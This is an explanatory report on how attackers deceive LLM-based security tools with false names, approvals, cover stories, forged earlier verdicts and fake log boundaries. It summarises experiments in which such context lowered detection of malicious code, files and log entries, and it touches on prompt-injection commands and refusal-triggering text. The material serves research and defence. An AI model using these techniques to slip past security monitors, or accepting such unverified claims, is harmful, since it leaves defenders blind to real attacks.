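# Deceiving LLM-based security tools with false names, labels and context

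## What does an LLM security tool read, and who wrote it?

An LLM security tool uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to judge whether some activity, a piece of code, a file or a message is malicious. Security teams have adopted these tools because they have far more material to check than people to check it. Some of that material comes from attackers. For example, an attacker chooses the name of a malicious program and writes the description of a harmful code change. Text that accompanies the item being judged, such as names, labels, descriptions, comments and reports of earlier checks, is called contextual metadata. When someone writes it to make malicious activity look legitimate, it is called deceptive context.

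Much of the work is done by a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, analyses suspected attacks and responds to them. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research company, describes SOCs as "purveyors and curators" of security data in *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022). Most of that data is logs. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's computing assets. Each entry describes one event, such as a login, a web request or the start of a program. Detection software raises an alert when entries match a rule or look unusual.

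More alerts arrive than any team can read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban et al., 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies whose systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Junior analysts triage the alerts, deciding which to close and which to investigate. Almost none of the alerts are linked to real attacks. In one large security operations center that researchers measured, about 0.01% of daily alerts were. An analyst there who closed every alert unread would be right about 99.99% of the time but would miss every attack.

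### Instruction and evidence in one text

The simplest LLM security tool fetches a batch of log entries, flattens each into a row of field names and values, and pastes the rows into a prompt after an instruction to act as an analyst and classify them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes this design as common and uses it as the undefended baseline in its experiments. An older detection program checks whether a field matches an entry in a list. The LLM instead receives the operator's instruction, the attacker's request and the attacker's account of that request as ordinary words in a single text, and its verdict depends on how it interprets the whole.

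More elaborate tools gather their own evidence. The tool in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) starts with an alert and an overview of the network log. In the test, the alert was only "Suspicious behaviour". The overview lists the number of events and alerts, and the most frequent detection rules and addresses. An "investigator" call to the model then chooses up to four ready-made database queries, may write one more, and chooses keywords for searching the remaining text logs. A "summary" call condenses the results. A "verdict" call reads the summary and classifies the alert as malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. In the last case, the loop runs once more. The same models judged alerts significantly more accurately with this workflow than without it, so letting a tool read more is useful.

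The handover between the calls also has a drawback, because the verdict call receives only the summary. Suppose an attacker's program identifies itself as the company's own vulnerability scanner, and the summary mentions "requests from the company's scanner". The verdict call then receives the attacker's claim in the tool's own words, without its provenance, meaning reliable information about who or what produced a piece of text.

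### Which fields belong to whom

Besides triage, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh and Fevzi, 2025) lists log analysis and the detection of vulnerabilities in code as uses for LLMs. Teams want log summaries because a single incident may produce millions of entries, far more than a model can take in at once (*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, 2026). In code review, the tool reads a pull request (a proposed code change with a title, a description and commit messages) and looks for security holes. In malware analysis, it reads a suspicious script or code that an analyst has recovered from a program. A phishing filter reads emails and web pages that may be designed to steal passwords.

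Each use mixes text from outside with records that the defender keeps, or that a service the defender trusts keeps:

| Use | An outsider can write | Only the defender or a trusted service can write |
|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | User agent, requested web address, request body, domain names in lookups, usernames at login; after a break-in also process names, file names and command lines | Name and severity of the detection rule, time of receipt, network address at the other end of the connection, inventory of machines and their owners |
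| Log summaries | The same fields, over many entries, plus free-text messages | Event counts, timestamps, the server's response codes, the identity of the sensor |
| Code review | The code, its comments and variable names, title, description, commit messages, commit author and date | The account that logged in to submit the change, results of the defender's own tests and scans, reviewers' approvals |
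| Malware analysis | File name, icon, version information, comments and other text inside the file | The file's fingerprint (hash), a recording of its behaviour on an isolated test machine, where and when it turned up |
| Phishing filtering | Sender's display name, subject, body, link text, page title and page code, most email headers | Headers that the receiving mail server adds, its check of the sending domain, the history of earlier correspondence |

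Some records don't fit neatly into one column of the table. An attacker can't write the network address in a server's log but can choose which machine to connect from, so the address is accurate but may not mean much. Defender-written records also contain text from attackers. For example, a security vendor's alert title may include the attacker's file name. An intruder who gains administrator rights on a machine can often alter the logs stored there, which moves that whole row into the outsider's column. Pandey and Bhujang exclude that case by assuming a remote attacker with no credentials and no access to the logging system. Even this attacker controls the raw message and five named fields in their setup (user agent, web address, request body, domain lookup and attempted username).

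Ordinary users and machines usually generate most of a log's entries, but the attacker causes the ones that bear on an attack. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the hacker conference DEF CON, describes log contents as "in large part, written by attackers". That is probably too strong by volume, but it is right for the entries that bear on an attack.

### Fields in which the sender describes itself

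A user agent is the text that identifies a program in a web request, and the sender can write anything in it. MDN's *User Agent*, a reference page for web developers, gives the string that Google's crawler sends, which anyone can copy. A false user agent can also be harmless. Microsoft's *User-Agent*, part of the specification for one of its network protocols, has the client send a string that names Internet Explorer 5.5, but allows implementers to substitute their own product name. So whether a user agent matches the program that sent it is only weak evidence of whether the request is an attack.

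Other fields work the same way. A process name usually comes from the file name, which was chosen by whoever saved the file, and some programs change it while they run. The username in a failed login is whatever the visitor typed. A successful login is stronger evidence, because it shows that somebody held the right credentials, but the account may be fake. *Match Legitimate Name or Location*, a report by the security vendor Red Canary, notes that attackers create accounts and hostnames that mimic legitimate ones. Git, the standard program for tracking code changes, copies a commit author's name and email address from settings on the contributor's own computer and doesn't check them.

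Attackers used false names and labels long before language models. MITRE's *Masquerading* (2017), an entry in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods, covers manipulating an object's name, location or other features so that it looks legitimate "to users and/or security tools". It lists dozens of examples. The hacking group APT28 renamed the archiving program WinRAR, Sandworm Team passed off malicious installers as Windows update packages, and in one ransomware case the attackers used the victim company's name as the file name. A related entry, MITRE's *Match Legitimate Resource Name or Location*, gives the classic example of a malicious program named svchost.exe, after a standard part of Windows.

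Tricking a security tool with a false name is an old idea. An LLM-based tool also reads descriptions, comments and explanations, so an attacker can supply a reason along with the name, for instance that the activity is a test, that a manager approved it, or that an earlier scan found nothing.

### False claims, orders and hidden evidence

In SQL injection, an attacker sends a web server requests that contain database commands, hoping the server will run them. One way to get past an LLM security tool is to set the user agent to the name of the scanner that the company uses to test its own servers. This is deceptive context, because the attacker leaves the commands visible and only gives a false explanation for them.

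The attacker could instead use the same field to instruct the model which verdict to return. This is indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker puts the instruction in data the model will read rather than talking to the model. In ordinary evasion, the attacker changes the evidence itself by encoding commands so they no longer look like commands, spreading requests over weeks, or deleting log entries afterwards.

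A fairly good test is whether the text could be true or false. "This is the company's scanner" could be either, but an order or an encoded request could not, because neither is a claim.

Some real attacks fit more than one of these categories. Renaming malware after a Windows component makes a false claim and also evades any rule that searches for the old name. In one class of attack that Pandey and Bhujang test, a forged note from a security administrator claims that the log entry is approved and instructs the model to mark it harmless. They count this as prompt injection. A success rate for the claim and instruction together can't be used to determine which has more effect.

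The distinction matters mainly for defence. A filter that searches for commands won't catch a false scanner name, because the name contains no command. Telling the model to treat everything in the log as data, not instructions, doesn't seem to help much either, because a false claim is data. A record that bears on the claim and that the attacker can't write or alter, such as the company's own schedule of scans, would show that the claim is false.

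### Is this social engineering?

In security, "social engineering" means attacks that deceive a person instead of breaking a machine. Vuorinen and Mäkinen argue in *Social Engineering of AI Agents*, a June 2026 conference paper, that the term now fits machines too. They say con artists succeed less through eloquence than through "fabrication", which means falsifying the cues a victim uses to work out what is going on. An LLM agent (a model that can call other programs, or "tools") also relies on cues. It picks a tool by reading the tool's name and description, without seeing the code behind them, so someone who rewrites the description can change the agent's choice while it carries on with its normal task.

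Their experiment gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, six tools and twenty office tasks, and ran each task three times. The only thing that varied was the description of a web search tool. With neutral wording the model chose web search in 8 of 60 runs. A mild recommendation brought 9. A description that presented the tool as official and mandatory brought 21, while a rival tool that could fetch the same kind of information fell from 16 to 3. That is a rise of 2.6 times. (The paper's conclusion gives 12.8 times, but this figure compares the gain from the strong wording with the gain from the mild one.)

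This is weak evidence for a broad thesis. The model ran at the setting that makes its answers as repeatable as possible, so three runs of a task add little information beyond the first, and nearly all of the increase comes from four tasks in which the model switched tools. Nobody asked the model to judge whether anything was malicious. The strong wording reads as much like an order as a claim, which blurs the line that Vuorinen and Mäkinen draw between fabrication and prompt injection. They present the result as an existence proof, which seems about right.

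The comparison still holds in an important respect, since the attack needs no bug. Vuorinen and Mäkinen also suggest that fabrication works best where a situation already has several plausible readings. Alert triage is full of such situations, because an innocent explanation is usually correct.

It fits less well in other respects. They go too far in holding that an agent, unlike a person, can't be talked into knowingly breaking its rules, so that the deception has to pass as legitimate action. Users have often argued chatbots out of their rules. A more useful difference is that a suspicious analyst can phone the colleague who supposedly approved the scan, and an analyst who is fooled will remember it next week. A model with no access to other records has only the text it is given, and an attacker with a copy of the same model can test the deception on it as often as needed.

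### Three measures

Recall is the share of malicious items that a tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose a tool reviews 1,000 alerts, 20 of them from real attacks, and flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%.

Attacks are usually much rarer than in this example. Ndichu and colleagues report one real attack in 10,000 alerts. At that proportion, the same tool, with its 5% false-alarm rate, would raise about 500 false alarms for every real attack. Teams therefore have good reason to want a tool that readily accepts innocent explanations.

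The suppression rate is the share of malicious items that the tool labels benign after an attacker adds deceptive context. Suppose an attacker adds such context to all 20 malicious alerts, and the tool then labels 11 of them benign. The suppression rate is 11/20, or 55%. If the tool had already missed two of those 11 before the attack, the false context accounts for only the other nine, so a suppression rate means little without the result on the untouched items. The false positive rate is still 5% because nobody changed the harmless alerts, so a team that tracked only false alarms would not notice the increase in missed malicious alerts.

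With only two labels, recall is 100% minus the suppression rate, which here gives 45%. Many tools also have a label such as "uncertain", so an attack can go unflagged without being counted as benign. Summaries are even harder to score, because a summary can omit the attack without using the word "benign".

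## What kinds of false context do attackers use?

Attackers can lie about who is acting, who approved the activity, what it is for, or what an earlier check found to make an LLM security tool overlook an attack. They can also format text so that it appears to come from the tool itself. Most of the deceptive context in published experiments fits one of these five kinds. Sorting the text by what it claims is more useful than sorting it by where it appears, because many fields can carry several kinds of claim, and the claim determines which record would disprove it. For example, a list of the company's scanners can help expose a false scanner name, but the security team's own calendar is needed to show that nobody approved a test.

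### Identity: who or what is acting

An identity claim is often just a name. The name can appear in a user agent, a process or file name, an account name, a commit's author field, an email's display name, or the product details stored inside a program. Suppose a program copies a customer database at two in the morning under the name of the company's backup software. Backup software copies large amounts of data at night, so a reader who accepts the name will probably accept the behaviour too.

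Attackers give false names to many kinds of object, as MITRE's list of look-alike names shows. The malware Mini Shai-Hulud sends a user agent that imitates Git's. Cyclops Blink renames its running process to look like part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In the 2025 attacks in Poland that used wipers (data-destroying malware), the intruders created rules that mimicked the name of an institution already in a network device's configuration. Attackers often imitate security products. The hacking group APT41 has tried to pass off files as antivirus software, and MuddyWater has used names associated with Windows Defender. Such names can make suspicious behavior look legitimate, because real security software also inspects other programs and keeps running after a restart.

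Attackers also disguise accounts. MITRE records that the group Dragonfly created accounts disguised as backup and service accounts, and that Sandworm Team added accounts named "admin" and "система" (Russian for "system") during its 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid. A service account belongs to a program, so no employee will review its activity and report actions they didn't take. MITRE recommends auditing accounts to make sure each has a defined purpose.

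The names of variables and functions in source code suggest what each part does. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) groups these names with comments and documentation as the natural-language channel, which people read but the compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) ignores. An attacker can therefore rename variables and functions without changing what the program does.

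Whether a model corrects a wrong name seems to depend on how readable the rest of the code is. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a small physics simulation with misleading names, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes objects apart. When the code was readable, the model followed the mathematics and corrected the names. Guzmán Lorenzo then obfuscated the code, making it hard for people to follow, and asked the model to restore it. The wrong names appeared in the restored code in all eight baseline runs and in all five runs with a second program. In 15 of 17 runs, the model described the operation correctly in a comment but kept the wrong name in the code.

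Instructions to check the names made no difference in nine runs. The paper counts twelve, but three used the plain request to deobfuscate. Asking instead for a fresh implementation cut the share of runs with wrong names to 20% for the simulation and zero for the other program.

This is a small case study by one person, who also designed the test programs and scored some results by hand. It measured whether names survive and did not ask the model for a security verdict. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which compares how people and models understand obfuscated code, reports that misleading names can confuse both and lead models to confident wrong answers. It warns that malware authors could exploit this by choosing harmless-looking names. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning were less affected.

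### Authority: who approved it

An authority claim is a statement that a trusted person or team wrote or approved something. It usually takes a sentence to make, so it tends to appear in log messages, code comments, commit messages and pull request descriptions. For example, an attacker might add a note beside a series of hostile requests claiming that they are part of a penetration test (a mock attack that the target has agreed to). A tool that accepts the note can identify the requests as an attack and still close the alert. Attackers can use authority claims to excuse almost any behaviour, because an approval doesn't have to explain the behaviour it covers.

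Identity claims and authority claims are hard to separate when they concern a person. MITRE treats look-alike account names separately from impersonation of specific people or organisations. In *Impersonation*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the attacker poses as someone trusted, such as an executive or a supplier, to persuade the target to do something. A maintainer's name in a commit's author field is an identity claim, and a remark about the author's seniority or experience adds an authority claim.

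In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested remarks of the second sort, which they link to the halo effect, the tendency to let a good impression in one respect influence judgement in another. One version of the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer who used to work at Project Zero, Google's well-known team of vulnerability researchers. Another attributed it to a long-time contributor with thousands of accepted changes, mostly to improve speed. That record has little to do with security, yet it also shifted the verdicts of several models.

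### Purpose: what it is for

A purpose claim gives an innocent reason for the suspicious feature. The usual reasons are maintenance, research, training, a security competition or a product's test of its own functions. Attackers can put the claim in a comment, page title, web address, pull request description or text inside a program. For example, the title of a fake login page might say that the page belongs to a university course on recognising phishing. A page for such a course would look like a phishing page, so the evidence against the fake page now seems to support the claim. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) call this "legitimate pretexting" in *Clouding the Mirror*, a study of phishing filters.

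Attackers can also claim a mundane purpose. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), a set of test pull requests for AI reviewers, includes a description that presents a vulnerable change as routine "API normalization", which roughly means tidying up how programs call one another. The description doesn't mention security, so it gives the reviewer little reason to look for a security problem.

How well a purpose claim works seems to depend on how much of the evidence it explains. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI* (an unrelated paper that shares its name with Wu and Nita-Rotaru's), added cover stories to malicious Windows programs without changing what the programs did. They started with 35 files that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, had labelled malicious, and compared three stories:

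| Cover story | Files relabelled benign |
|---|---|
| The file is an academic sample | 14 of 35 (40.0%) |
| The file belongs to an authorised penetration test | 18 of 35 (51.4%) |
| The file is a security product testing itself | 29 of 35 (82.9%) |

Choi and colleagues argue that the academic story leaves the suspicious features unexplained and that the penetration test story requires the model to accept an approval without proof. A security product, by contrast, has ordinary reasons to record the screen, read the clipboard and stay on the machine after a restart. That explanation is plausible and fits their weaker result on Linux malware. Much of that malware resembled the kind that takes over routers and cameras, and a story about a security product changed the verdict on only 16 of 40 files.

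The comparison of stories used only one model and one run per file, though. Two other models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, never classified a file as benign, even when given a fuller version of the most effective story, but they often downgraded "malicious" to "suspicious". The fuller version added a product identity and matching dates and version details to the purpose claim, as a careful attacker probably would.

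### Prior verdict: what an earlier check found

A prior-verdict claim is a statement that an earlier check found the item safe. It can appear in a code comment, a commit message, a forged report or an analyst's note in a log. For example, an attacker might claim in a comment above a faulty function that a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it) found no way to trigger the fault. The aim is to make the reader think that a better-equipped reviewer has already checked the code.

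Shahriar and colleagues connect such claims to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. They tested a strong claim, that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE", and a softer one, that the code had passed the checks that run before a change is merged.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru wrote false comments in ten styles to make AI reviewers miss a common programming fault. Four styles only present the claim differently, for instance as a short note or a step-by-step analysis. The other six invent support for it: false output from four kinds of analysis tool, false test results, and false statements about the code that calls the function. False tool output worked better than false test results. When one detector rejected the test results, its explanation was that tests "might not cover all real-world scenarios". Wu and Nita-Rotaru also point out that a tool can't simply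 verify everything it reads, because checking a claim about an analyser's result may mean running that analyser again, which takes far more work than a normal review.

The statements about calling code are hard to place in any five-category scheme. "Every caller checks this value first" is a claim about how the rest of the program behaves, and it mentions no person, purpose or earlier review of the code. It is closest to a prior verdict, because it implies that somebody traced all the callers.

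Prior verdicts also overlap with authority. In *SEVRA-BENCH*'s "Review Bias" class, the attacker makes up an expert's assessment of the pull request. It helps to distinguish permission from findings, because checking a claim of permission requires the person who supposedly gave it or a record of it, whereas anyone with the right tools can check a scan result by repeating the scan.

### Structural mimicry: text that looks like the tool's own

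Structural mimicry is text formatted to look like the tool's own output or the end of its input. It works best in fields that accept punctuation and longer text, such as web addresses in logs or comments in a page's code. An attacker might end a web address with characters that resemble a log's closing marker, followed by a line formatted like a final classification. A model that misreads the boundary will treat the log as finished and the attacker's line as the tool's own conclusion.

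Koide and colleagues treat the fake boundary as an auxiliary technique that strengthens others, which is reasonable because the boundary needs something to follow it. It still belongs with false context because it falsely implies that the tool wrote that line.

The step-by-step analysis that Wu and Nita-Rotaru put in comments, their most persuasive style, is a borderline case. Such a comment reports a verdict, but it also resembles the reasoning that the detector would otherwise generate, and the detector's later reasoning tended to adopt the invented premises.

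### How the published schemes compare

The published schemes classify attacks by different criteria. Pandey and Bhujang sort attack text in logs into four classes: direct override, persona hijack, context manipulation and obfuscated payloads. Shahriar and colleagues start from psychological biases and pick the three that match context a code reviewer normally receives. Koide and colleagues list techniques and, separately, six places ("surfaces") where an attack can appear: a page's metadata, its scripts and comments, its visible content, its invisible content, images and other embedded resources, and the web address. Any of these places can hold a false purpose or a command, so they don't correspond to kinds of claim, and the table below uses only the techniques from this scheme.

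| Kind of text | Pandey and Bhujang (logs) | Shahriar and colleagues (code) | Koide and colleagues (phishing pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No class | Halo effect, in part: describes the author without a name | No class |
| Authority | Persona hijack, usually with an instruction attached | Halo effect, for authorship; nothing on approval | No class |
| Purpose | No class | No class; "framing" changes the request to the model | Legitimate pretexting |
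| Prior verdict | Context manipulation, in part: forged analyst notes | Anchoring effect | No class |
| Structural mimicry | Context manipulation: false end of the log | No class | Parser boundary confusion |
| Direct command | Direct override, obfuscated payload | Outside its scope | Role hijacking, tool/function hijacking |
| Text meant to cause a refusal | No class | Outside its scope | Safety policy triggering |
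| Bulk | No class | Outside its scope | Content flooding |

The table's terms "persona hijack" and "role hijacking" can be confused. In a persona hijack, the attacker poses as someone with authority, such as a security administrator, whereas in role hijacking the attacker gives the model a new role, such as that of a careless user who knows little about computers.

The meaning of "framing" varies even more. Shahriar and colleagues compared a request to verify that code follows security guidelines with a request to find violations of them. They also varied whether the prompt stressed the consequences of false alarms or of missed flaws. The operator normally writes that part of the prompt, so an outside attacker could not change it. *SEVRA-BENCH* and *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), a study of automated code review, put the framing in the text of the pull request, which an attacker can control.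 Framing of that sort is usually a purpose claim.

None of the three schemes in the table has a class for a plain false name. MITRE's masquerading entry covers names well but leaves out most other kinds of false context. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1036 Masquerading* lists twelve sub-techniques, covering things like names, file types, signatures and process details. None covers a stated reason, an approval or an earlier scan, presumably because older detection programs couldn't read them.

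General schemes for prompt injection have a different gap. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes attacks along nine dimensions, such as whether a reviewer can read the injected instruction directly, whether it takes effect only under a certain condition, and whether it tries to change what the model remembers for later tasks. A false scanner name contains no instruction to describe in this way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, comes closer by including instructions disguised as statements of fact. But "This is the company's scanner" doesn't need to work as an instruction, because a model that treats it as true will reach the wrong verdict while following the operator's instructions.

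### Commands, refusals and bulk

Researchers often report three other techniques together with false context, because the text arrives in the same fields. One is the direct command, which current models often ignore when it is crude. In Pandey and Bhujang's classification test, direct overrides never produced a benign label. Choi and colleagues compared explicit override commands with their full cover story on identical files. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the commands flipped the verdict on none of the 35 files, and the cover story flipped it on 30. The obfuscated payloads in Pandey and Bhujang's scheme are also commands, with a prefix that makes them look like encoded data.

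Some attackers instead include material that a model's safety rules forbid it to discuss, hoping the model will refuse to continue. Such text has appeared in real malware. Koide and colleagues count a refusal as a success for the attacker, because an automated filter then has no verdict to act on. But a refusal is easier for a defender to handle than a false "benign" verdict, because the software around the model can detect the missing answer and pass the item to a person.

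Attackers can also use bulk, either by burying the important lines under harmless material or by making the model produce so much output that it runs out of time or budget. Koide and colleagues' "content flooding" is mainly the second method. Neither method requires a false statement, although the harmless material may contain some.

### Why a plausible name is harder to filter than a command

Commands to an AI model are unusual in a web server's log, so a filter can search for typical phrases, such as requests to disregard earlier instructions, and remove little that an analyst needs. But a scanner's name appears in the log every time the real scanner runs. If an attacker copies the name exactly, a filter that reads only that field cannot distinguish the false entries from the real ones, so it must allow both or block both. Blocking both would hide the real scanner's name from analysts.

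Detectors can miss even actual instructions when the wording is mild. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three specialised prompt-injection detectors on a harmless-sounding instruction inside a longer document. They put the probability of an attack at 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. The detector that gave 0.070 had given the same instruction 0.523 on its own, so the surrounding document hid most of the signal. The study attributes the misses to the detectors looking for harmful content, and a false name would give them even less to find.

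*NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack that needs no suspicious statement. It changes only the names in a file, in a way that leads an AI coding agent to write a security flaw when it completes the code. Four conventional analysers and three AI-based ones found none of the targeted flaws in the altered files, because the flaws don't exist until the agent writes them. The attack aims to create a flaw rather than make existing malware look harmless, but it poses the same problem for a filter, since each name is unremarkable and only its relation to the rest of the code is wrong.

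Longer false claims give a defender more to check. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated the cover story as a warning sign, on the grounds that legitimate products rarely contain remarks excusing their own behaviour. It also compared the functions a file used with those expected of the product it was disguised as. A one-word user agent contains no such remarks and implies little that the rest of the log entry could contradict.

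## Why does an unchecked claim change the model's verdict?

An LLM code scanner's verdict can depend on the claims it is given as well as on the code. Shahriar and colleagues therefore write the verdict as a function f(C, S), where S is the piece of code and C is the context, meaning the task instruction and anything else the prompt includes about the code. The function equals 1 if the model flags the code as vulnerable and 0 if it labels the code safe. If context had no influence, changing C alone would never change the verdict, so an experimenter can measure the influence by holding S fixed and varying C.

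Their June 2026 study compares a reassuring context, C⁺, with an alarming one, C⁻, and defines susceptibility as a nonzero difference in how often the model flags the same code:

Pr[f(C⁺, S) = 1] − Pr[f(C⁻, S) = 1] ≠ 0

In their results, they instead subtract the flag rate under the reassuring context from the rate under the alarming one, separately for vulnerable and harmless code. A positive gap therefore means that the alarming context produced more flags. For example, LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, flagged 28.3% of vulnerable C and C++ functions when the prompt reported that an automated analysis had marked them safe, and 69.2% when it reported the opposite. The recall gap is 40.9 percentage points on identical code.

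### Eight models, the same code

The study varied three cues: who wrote the code, how the prompt framed the task, and what an earlier check had found. Each cue had two wordings, each with a reassuring and an alarming version. For authorship, one wording attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The other attributed it to either a prolific contributor or a newcomer whose earlier contribution to another project had failed because it was inefficient.

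Five of the eight models were open, so anyone can download them: LLaMA 4, LLaMA 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder and Mistral Small 3. The commercial ones were GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The C and C++ test set had 435 vulnerable functions and 435 harmless counterparts. The Java set (1,242 snippets) and the Python set (970 snippets) contained only vulnerable code, so they can be used to measure recall but not the false positive rate.

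Of the 144 recall gaps, 133 were statistically significant. To compare models, Shahriar and colleagues divided the size of each gap by the model's recall under a neutral prompt, ignoring its direction. LLaMA 3.3's neutral recall was 52.2%, so its gap of 40.9 points is a relative shift of 78%. The averages over all eight models were lower:

| Cue | Average relative shift in recall | Open models compared with commercial ones |
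|---|---|---|
| Task framing | 33.2% | about 1.7 times as susceptible |
| Earlier result (anchoring) | 23.5% | about 2.4 times |
| Author (halo effect) | 18.4% | about 6 times |

A relative measure exaggerates shifts in models with low neutral recall, and two of the open models had neutral recall below 40% on C and C++. But that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the framing gaps on this code were also larger in absolute terms, averaging about 27 percentage points in the open models and 15 in the commercial ones.

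The effect also depended on the wording. A sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code, such as avoiding delays, cut average recall on C and C++ by 25.4 points. A corresponding warning about security breaches left recall almost unchanged, perhaps because models already associate vulnerability detection with breaches. Among claims about earlier results, an explicit "safe" verdict usually lowered recall more than a statement that the code had passed its pre-merge checks.

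*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's average grade for a piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt's metadata contained an earlier score, and that it made little difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. But the researchers had picked the writing task because it showed a strong response.

### Models that react in reverse

Framing shifted every model's verdicts in the expected direction, but the other cues sometimes had the opposite effect. GPT 5.2 flagged more code, both vulnerable and harmless, when the prompt credited it to the security engineer, and its recall fell by 9 points when the prompt reported an earlier "vulnerable" verdict. Mistral also went against an explicit earlier verdict, but it responded to the milder wording as expected. Shahriar and colleagues leave the cause of these reversals open.

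A small average gap can also hide a large influence on individual verdicts. On the C and C++ code, Claude missed 12 flaws only under the engineer's name and 15 others only under the junior developer's. These differences nearly cancelled out, so its recall was almost the same for both names. An attacker who could test both names on a particular flaw would still gain from choosing the one that made Claude miss it.

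### A shifted threshold

Reassuring context could lower recall by making a model worse at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. It could also lower recall without affecting that ability, by making the model require more evidence before it flags anything. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities by treating the detector as giving each item a suspicion score and flagging those above a threshold.

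*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. H is recall, FA is the false positive rate, and z converts a percentage into a distance on the normal bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average scores of vulnerable and harmless items, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher c means the detector flags fewer items.

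The alert-triage tool from the earlier example has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so z(H) is 1.28, z(FA) is −1.65 and d′ is 2.93. If reassuring text raises the threshold by one unit, the two z values drop to 0.28 and −2.65. This leaves d′ at 2.93, but recall falls to 61% and the false positive rate to 0.4%. The tool now flags about 12 of the 20 real attacks instead of 18, and 4 of the 980 harmless alerts instead of 49.

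If an attacker added the text only to the malicious alerts, the tool would lose the same six detections and still raise 49 false alarms.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a real example. These are its rates on the C and C++ functions in Shahriar and colleagues' anchoring test, with d′ and c worked out from them:

| Earlier result in the prompt | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
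| "Safe" | 61.2% | 51.3% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| None | 73.1% | 63.5% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| "Vulnerable" | 89.2% | 83.7% | 0.26 | −1.11 |

The claim moved the threshold a long way and hardly changed the model's ability to separate the two kinds of code.

Shahriar and colleagues plotted the change in false positive rate against the change in recall for all 48 combinations of model, cue and wording on the C and C++ code. The fitted line had a slope of 0.994 (r = 0.965), so a cue that raised recall by ten points typically raised the false positive rate by about ten points too. They compare the context to a volume knob that controls how readily a model flags code. Some models react in reverse, so a cue that makes other models flag more code makes these models flag less.

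The models' explanations fit this account. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 missed a flaw under both the neutral prompt and the junior developer's name but flagged the code under the security engineer's name. Its explanation identified the real flaw in only two of these cases, was partly right in two more and was wrong in five. In one of those five, duplicate names in an input file could crash the program, but the model reported a memory problem that didn't exist.

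### How far the threshold explanation goes

A slope near 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because recall and the false positive rate move together point for point mainly when a detector can barely tell items it should flag from items it shouldn't. In the triage example, the shifted threshold cut recall by 29 points but the false positive rate by less than 5. Most of these models could barely tell vulnerable functions from harmless ones. Under the neutral prompt, LLaMA 4 flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of the harmless ones, and in six of the eight models the two rates were within five points of each other.

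The test set partly explains this, because each harmless function is the repaired version of a vulnerable one and may differ from it by only a few lines. The study supports the claim that context changes how readily a model flags code, but skill at telling vulnerable code from harmless code was already so low that the study could hardly have detected a drop in it.

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, framing code as free of bugs cut GPT-4o-mini's detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6% and raised the share of repaired files it cleared from 3.2% to 98.0%. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to tell AI-written texts from human ones and told them what share was AI-written. Raising that stated share from 20% to 80% shifted the decision threshold towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. The study concludes that the threshold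 depends on both the model and the prompt. A team therefore can't measure a scanner's threshold once and assume it will hold for every submission.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on an easier task, checking restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Every wrong recommendation contradicted a review in the prompt. The recommending assistant's claims about how thoroughly it had checked its answer varied, up to a false claim that it had verified the very requirement it got wrong. The models still caught over 99% of the errors, but the claims made some of them reject more correct recommendations. For the most affected model, the share of correct recommendations it rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The two Claude models' rates barely changed.

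A claim of diligence can raise suspicion, much as the security engineer's name did with GPT 5.2. The experiment also suggests that a false claim does little to hide evidence in plain view. It doesn't test whether such a claim can hide flaws that the reader has to work out.

### Why subtle flaws are easier to hide

Moving the threshold changes the verdict only on items that score near it. In the triage example, raising the threshold by one unit leaves an attack flagged if it scored three units above the old threshold, but not if it scored half a unit above. Flaws with a recognisable pattern probably tend to score well above the threshold. For instance, when a program copies text into a fixed space without checking its length, the flaw is recognisable from a single line. A possible division by zero can be harder to spot, because a reviewer may have to follow a value through a whole function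 that otherwise looks correct.

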